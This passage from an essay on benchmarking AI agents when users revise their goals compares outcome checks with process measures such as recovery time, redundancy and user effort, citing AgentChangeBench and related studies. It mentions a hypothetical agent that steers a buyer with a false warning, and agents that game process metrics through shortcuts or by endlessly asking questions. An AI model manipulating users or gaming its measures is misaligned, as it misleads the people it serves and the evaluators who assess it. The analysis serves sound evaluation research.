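The best argument for scoring by the last goal is that users should decide for themselves what they want. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. An assistant that refuses follows her earlier instruction, but it also overrules an adult's choice about what she eats. A benchmark that scores by the first goal would reward the refusal.

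An agent's influence can also help the user. If the warning about basic laptops had been true, Marta would have made a better-informed choice, and scoring by her first goal would have penalised the agent for good advice.

The last goal is also the easiest to check, because the user has usually stated it and a program can compare the result with it. Nobody has stated the goal Marta would endorse on reflection. Carroll and colleagues doubt that researchers could infer such a goal from a person's behaviour, because they would have to separate what the person really wants from mistakes, moods and false beliefs. Designers could write such a goal into a simulated user, but they would then be scoring against a planted goal again.

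Respect for the user's own say is a weaker argument when the agent has misled the user. Carroll and colleagues describe a debate about when it is acceptable to nudge people towards a choice. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein accept a nudge if the person is better off afterwards in their own judgement. Pettigrew objects that a manipulated person might also judge themselves better off, and proposes that the person should approve of the nudge both before and after it. The persuader passes Paul and Sunstein's test as long as Marta believes the warning, but fails Pettigrew's because she is unlikely to have agreed beforehand to be misled. The man with the cake would probably have agreed to look at photographs, so the agent that showed them passes both tests.

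*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), a paper on moral preferences, similarly argues that an AI should follow legitimate changes and may need to ignore illegitimate ones, and that telling them apart requires understanding what caused the change. Marta's goal changed because the agent made a false statement, which appears in the conversation but not in any version of her goal.

Scoring by the last goal is enough when the agent can't affect that goal. Carroll and colleagues call a person's reward function uninfluenceable if it develops the same way whatever the agent does. The tests by Tack and colleagues and IntentFlux meet this condition because their designers planned the user's changes in advance. In Drift-Bench++, a question can trigger a change, but the new goal comes from a prepared set, so the agent has little opportunity to talk the user into an easier one.

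If the agent can persuade the user, designers also need to check whether it caused the change in goal. With a simulated user, they could repeat the conversation several times with an agent that carries out instructions but offers no opinions. If Marta ends up wanting the powerful laptop only when she talks to the persuasive agent, that agent probably caused the change. Researchers can't rerun a conversation with a real person, but they could randomly assign buyers to the two agents and compare how many end up wanting the more expensive model.

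This comparison follows Carroll and colleagues' definition of influence as any difference from how the person's preferences would have developed without the agent. It would flag both the photographs of tarts and the false warning. Telling them apart requires process scoring, which examines what the agent showed or told the user.

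## Scoring the collaboration as well as the result

Process scoring can show that an agent misled Marta, but researchers more often use it to measure how quickly an agent adjusts to a change and how much effort the user has to make. A benchmark could report these measures alongside the check on the result or in place of it.

### How AgentChangeBench scores a conversation

*AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) tested customer-service agents on 315 tasks in banking, retail and air travel. It adapted 164 tasks from τ²-bench and added new ones. The paper's summary mentions 2,835 task sequences, which would match three models attempting each task three times.

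Each task lists the customer's goals in order, such as proving their identity, reviewing transactions and disputing a charge. The simulated customer moves to the next goal after four messages about the current one, after a helpful step, or when the agent asks whether there is anything else. The customer often tells the agent about the change.

Some of these goal changes are milder than a change of mind. In the paper's example, a customer opens with "Unlock my card, then file a dispute for an unauthorized charge." The benchmark counts moving from the card to the dispute as a change of goal, although the customer asked for both at the start.

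Success is a weighted average of three percentages:

success = 0.25 × information + 0.45 × actions + 0.30 × conduct.

The information score is the share of required facts that the agent passes on, and the actions score is the share of required steps it carries out. The conduct score is the share of statements about the agent's behaviour that are true, such as that it verified the customer's identity before unlocking the card. On the new retail tasks, GPT-4o scored 11.4% on information, 63.0% on actions and 64.9% on conduct, so its success score was 50.7%.

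The other measures concern how the agent got there:

| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Tool efficiency | 0.6 × share of tool calls that run without error + 0.4 × share with valid inputs |
| Redundancy | Share of tool calls that repeat an identical call within three turns, or go beyond two calls to the same function in a batch |
| Recovery time | Turns from the change of goal until the agent acknowledges the new goal, first uses a relevant tool, and achieves the goal |
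| Recovery rate | Share of changes that the agent acknowledges without transferring the customer to a human |

If the customer changes goals at turn 10 and the agent acknowledges the change at turn 12, uses a relevant tool at turn 13 and finishes at turn 15, the three recovery times are 2, 3 and 5 turns. The change counts as recovered because the agent acknowledged it at turn 12, and it would still count if the agent never achieved the new goal.

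### Similar success, different service

Tool efficiency was above 95% for all three models on every set of tasks, so it hardly separates them. The other measures differ much more. These are results for the new tasks, in percent:

| Tasks | Agent | Success | Recovery rate | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | GPT-4o | 50.7 | 88.0 | 89.1 |
| Retail | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.3 | 53.5 | 66.5 |
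| Airline | GPT-4o | 59.5 | 92.2 | 13.5 |
| Airline | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 69.9 | 79.2 | 24.1 |
| Banking | GPT-4o | 51.3 | 79.3 | 61.5 |
| Banking | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 57.5 | 58.5 | 71.8 |

On the retail tasks, GPT-4o and Gemini had almost the same success rate, but GPT-4o recovered from far more of the goal changes. On the airline and banking tasks, Claude had the higher success rate and GPT-4o the higher recovery rate, so which agent ranks first depends on the measure.

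The recovery rate mostly reflects how often the agent gave up and transferred the customer to a human. In every set of results that lists both figures for these three models, the recovery and transfer rates add up to between 96% and 100%, so an agent that didn't transfer the customer nearly always acknowledged the change. On the retail tasks, GPT-4o transferred the customer after 12% of changes and Gemini after 45%. The success scores don't show this difference, which matters to a company that has to staff a help desk.

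Transferring a customer to a human can also be the right decision. Johnson's dispute ended in an error message, and Johnson then asked about wire transfer limits, which the agent had no tool to look up. Passing the case to a human was reasonable, but it can't count as a recovery under the rule. The agents also faced different numbers of goal changes on the same tasks (50 for GPT-4o and 71 for Gemini in retail), perhaps because some conversations ended before the customer reached the later goals.

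High redundancy isn't always waste. Exact repeats account for 58 points of GPT-4o's 89% redundancy, and the batch rule accounts for the other 31. An agent could break the batch rule by looking up three different orders the customer asked about.

The most striking comparison in the paper's summary, between GPT-4o's 92.2% recovery rate on airline changes and Gemini's 48.6%, is unreliable. The detailed results give no recovery rate for Gemini on those tasks because the researchers lacked the credits to assess it. The paper's main table also lists Claude's results on the older retail tasks as its results on the new ones. The retail comparison between GPT-4o and Gemini doesn't have this problem, since the main table and the detailed results agree on it.

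### Collaborative effort scaling

AgentChangeBench counts the agent's wasted steps but not the user's. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2025) measure how much users get in return for their effort in *Task Completion Agents are Not Ideal Collaborators* (also known as *Completion ≠ Collaboration*). In one case, a maths professor used language models to help prove a new theorem. The models made one useful suggestion but also generated many proof attempts with subtle errors, and the professor concluded that working alone would have been faster.

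The collaborative effort scaling framework divides a conversation into rounds. After each round *k*, it records the user's effort so far and the utility *U*ₖ, the value of what the user and agent have achieved together. Effort could be the number of rounds or the amount of text the user has to read. Utility could include what the user has learned. With a good collaborator, utility keeps rising as the user puts in more effort.

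Three numbers, each averaged over all tasks, summarise the curve:

- Overall utility is the highest *U*ₖ in the conversation.
- Refinement gain is the highest *U*ₖ minus the utility of the first draft.
- Usability drop is the utility at the point where an impatient user would leave, minus the utility at the end.

Suppose a travel plan scores 0.5 as a first draft, rises to 0.7 and ends at 0.6. An impatient user would have left after the draft. The overall utility is 0.7, the refinement gain is 0.2 and the usability drop is −0.1.

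Shen and colleagues tested the framework on travel planning with a simulated user played by GPT-4o. Conversations could last up to 30 rounds. Utility was the average of a common-sense score and a score for meeting the user's requirements. One version of each agent chose its next action directly, while the other first decided whether to message the user, work on the plan or wait.

| Model | Extra planning step | Score working alone | First draft | Best version | Final version | Usability drop | Tokens written by the user |
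|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.0 Sonnet | No | 0.617 | 0.643 | 0.680 | 0.672 | −0.138 | 541 |
| Claude 4.0 Sonnet | Yes | 0.617 | 0.647 | 0.681 | 0.665 | −0.232 | 678 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | 0.572 | 0.396 | 0.450 | 0.441 | −0.131 | 4,386 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 0.572 | 0.647 | 0.687 | 0.637 | −0.215 | 1,914 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.518 | 0.483 | 0.507 | 0.479 | −0.099 | 5,128 |
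| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.518 | 0.497 | 0.544 | 0.492 | −0.194 | 4,926 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | No | 0.482 | 0.498 | 0.534 | 0.496 | −0.090 | 2,921 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Yes | 0.482 | 0.514 | 0.539 | 0.498 | −0.154 | 3,599 |

Scoring only the final plan can miss differences in how well an agent serves an impatient user. The two versions of Claude 4.0 Sonnet produced final plans that scored about the same, but a user who lost patience would have left with a plan that scored 0.534 from the simpler version and 0.433 from the one with extra planning. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the planning step greatly improved the final plan and more than halved what the user had to write.

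Refinement gain can make a collaboration look better than it was, because it uses the best version of the plan and so can't be negative even if the plan gets worse. Of the four models tested with the planning step, GPT-4o had the largest gain (0.047), yet its final plans scored slightly below its first drafts. Both collaborative versions of GPT-4o also ended with lower scores than GPT-4o working alone, which contradicts Shen and colleagues' claim that collaboration consistently beats working alone.

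The usability drop depends on when the simulated user would lose patience, which a language model decides by rating the agent's progress. These ratings may be too high. In *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025), language models playing users gave average satisfaction scores above 1.9 out of 2 on every aspect they rated. If they rate progress as generously, real users would leave earlier than simulated ones.

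Shen and colleagues argue that users' goals evolve, but their simulated user's goal stays fixed. In their printed example, the opening request already states everything on the user's private list, including the $6,300 budget and the preference for Mexican and Indian food. The experiment shows that process measures can distinguish agents with similar results, but because the goal is fixed, it doesn't show how those agents behave when a goal changes. It also still checks the outcome by scoring the plan against the user's requirements after each round.

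### What people's ratings follow

Process measures would be more convincing if they predicted whether people are satisfied or go on to use the result. Imai, İnan and Alikhani (2026), in *From Task Success to Productive Success*, looked for such a link in sessions with real users. The tasks were planning travel, analysing tables, writing about related research and making a chart. A language model scored the quality of each result, and the researchers calculated the cost of the conversation as

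cost = user's tokens + 0.5 × agent's tokens,

because reading usually takes less time than writing. Among travel plans with the top quality score, the cost ranged from 854 to 60,324. These are the two extremes, but they show how much work an equally good result can hide.

Longer conversations correlated with higher quality in writing about research (0.55) but with lower quality in making charts (−0.48). A fixed penalty for length would therefore lower the scores of some useful conversations, including those in which users find out what they want.

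Users' ratings tracked neither quality nor cost well. Imai and colleagues examined six ratings, including satisfaction, confidence and the perceived quality of the result, and found that their correlations with judged quality all lay between −0.09 and 0.14. The judge's rubric may have missed what users cared about, although the judge's scores agreed fairly well with those of two of the researchers. Among results of similar quality, people were somewhat less satisfied after sessions with a higher cost (−0.24) but more confident in their charts (0.41). The other four ratings showed no clear relationship with cost.

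Agents asked questions or redirected in 44% of their turns in the best quarter of sessions, those that combined high quality with low cost, and in 27% in the worst quarter. However, the number of such turns was the same in both groups, averaging 1.81 per session. The best sessions were shorter, and because low cost is part of how they were ranked, a higher share of such turns follows almost automatically. The result therefore doesn't show that asking more questions would improve a session.

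Larger studies also find no single process measure that is a good proxy for satisfaction. *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (2026) analysed about 5,000 rated conversations with assistants for recipes and DIY. No feature of the conversation correlated strongly with the ratings. But people who completed their task gave an average rating of 4.17, compared with 3.05 for those who never started one. Finishing may have made people happier with the assistant, or people who already liked it may have been more likely to finish. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) predicts satisfaction with programming agents from a combination of features, including whether the agent completed the task.

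The best evidence on later use comes from *Kolab* (Hayati, Setiani and colleagues, 2026). It recorded 50 professionals using AI agents in their own work for about 115 hours and classified what happened to 692 of the agents' contributions. The professionals adopted 66% unchanged, modified 19% and rejected 15%. An architect, for instance, kept the zones in a floor plan by Claude but rebuilt the walls and corrected the route through the lobby.

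People rated the collaboration slightly lower in sessions where they more often worked in parallel with the agent (a correlation of −0.24). Hayati and colleagues suggest that coordinating their work with the agent's took extra effort. They also had current models predict the professionals' ratings from the recordings. GPT-6 Astra ranked the sessions best, with a correlation of 0.38, but no model had a smaller average error than always guessing the most common rating. An automatic judge of collaboration would therefore be a poor substitute for asking the people involved.

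None of these studies tested whether people are happier with agents that adjust faster after a goal changes, which is the evidence most needed to justify a measure such as recovery time.

### Arguments for replacing the outcome check

Shen and colleagues want to judge agents "not solely" by their final results, so they don't propose dropping the outcome check. But some of their criticisms could support dropping it.

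If a user has no goal at the start, nobody can write an answer key in advance. This is a good objection to a planted goal, but an outcome check only needs a goal by the time someone checks the result. In IntentFlux, for example, Zhang and colleagues checked only the final requirements. The professionals in the Kolab study had no planted goals, but they wrote criteria for each step's output and rated the results themselves. This is still an outcome check, though it takes more of a person's time than running a program.

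The agent may also have influenced the goal, as the persuader did with Marta. But she believed the false warning, so she would probably rate the collaboration highly too. A benchmark can examine what the agent told her and still check the laptop.

Another objection is that an agent can get a good result by guessing, which is why *Beyond Oracle Communication* separates Earned from Inferred success. But a lucky guess still gets the customer the right product, and over many tasks, wrong guesses lower the success rate. Guessing is mainly a problem when it works unusually well on a particular benchmark. An agent that always assumes the most common preference will do well if the simulated users are typical and badly if they are not. Measuring what the agent learned would reveal this, but the measure would work best alongside the success rate, since an agent can learn everything about a user and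 still buy the wrong thing.

### Arguments for keeping it

An agent can score well on many process measures without helping anyone. In AgentChangeBench, an agent that makes only one valid tool call has perfect tool efficiency and no redundancy. If it also acknowledges each change of goal and never transfers the customer, its recovery rate is 100%. Agents can learn such shortcuts in training, as the clarifier trained by Deng and colleagues did when it learned to keep asking for additional information.

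Designers can make the measures harder to satisfy, for example by timing how long the agent takes to achieve the new goal rather than to acknowledge it. But they then need an outcome check to know when the agent has achieved the goal. *Beyond Oracle Communication* also depends on an outcome check, because it measures reaction speed only in conversations that eventually succeed. It warns that an agent could react quickly in a few successful conversations while failing most tasks after the goal changes.

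An agent's pleasant manner can also raise ratings of the collaboration. In *CollabBench* (2026), 15 people worked with three versions of a small model. They described the version trained without a reward for its emotional tone as efficient but cold, and rated it lower, especially for trust and empathy. With so few people, the size of this effect is uncertain. Users can reasonably value warmth, but a rating that mixes warmth with usefulness can't show whether an agent followed the user's latest request. Counts of turns, repeated corrections or tokens avoid this problem, but they don't measure whether the result was right.

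The outcome check is practical because a program can often apply it consistently and with few resources, even after the goal has changed. But it may check too little. A program that checks only for the right ticket would miss the £38 that Priya's agent wasted on the first one. Designers can include some costs like this in the check, but they have to anticipate them.

### Three designs and one cake

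The birthday cake example shows how the designs differ. A man asks for chocolate, then changes his request to lemon. Agent A acknowledges the change at once and orders lemon. Agent B keeps discussing chocolate until the man has repeated himself three times, then orders lemon. Agent C acknowledges the change at once but orders chocolate.

| Design | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only, current goal | Pass | Pass | Fail |
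| Process only, speed of acknowledgement | Fast | Slow | Fast |
| Outcome with process beside it | Pass, fast | Pass, slow | Fail, fast |

The outcome check can't tell A from B, and the process measure can't tell A from C. Reporting both separates all three.

Combining them into one score would lose some of this information. If a correct cake and a fast response earned half a point each, B and C would tie at 0.5, although only one of them brought the right cake. The combined measure used by Imai and colleagues has the same weakness. It subtracts cost from quality after putting both on a common scale, on which 0 is average for the task and 1 is one standard deviation above it:

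productivity = *z*(quality) − *z*(cost).

A session with quality of −0.5 and cost of −1 scores 0.5, the same as one with quality of 0.5 and average cost. The first produced a below-average result at below-average cost, and the second produced an above-average result at average cost. The combined score is useful for studying how sessions differ, but someone choosing an agent needs to see quality and cost separately.

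### Matching the design to the change

When users revise their goals, the evidence favours checking the outcome against the current goal and also measuring the process. The most useful process measures are how long the agent takes to produce work that fits the new requirement, how often the user has to repeat that requirement, and whether the agent does anything irreversible in the meantime. Scoring only the process would pass agent C, even though a test of revised goals should catch its mistake.

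The same design suits switched tasks if the benchmark checks every task the user wanted completed, not only the last. AgentChangeBench checks actions for several goals, and its retail results are the clearest evidence that process measures add information. The evidence mostly covers announced switches, so it's less clear how well these measures would work for silent ones.

When a user's goal forms during the task, the user should judge the outcome wherever possible, and process measures must count for more in the score. A program can check the requirements the user ends up stating, but these may be incomplete or may reflect the agent's influence. The benchmark should therefore also record which options the agent showed, what it claimed about them and whether it let the user reject them. It shouldn't penalise every extra turn.

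No study has compared the three designs on formed goals, so this recommendation is more tentative. Measuring whether people use the result is promising because it needs no answer key, but the measure is ambiguous. When the architect rebuilt the walls, the agent's plan may have been faulty, or seeing it may have shown the architect what the lobby needed. People may also use a result that doesn't meet their needs. Participants in the study by Zheng and colleagues often accepted recommendations that broke a stated requirement. The measure would be more informative if evaluators also asked the architect why the walls had to move and checked later whether the layout was still in use.
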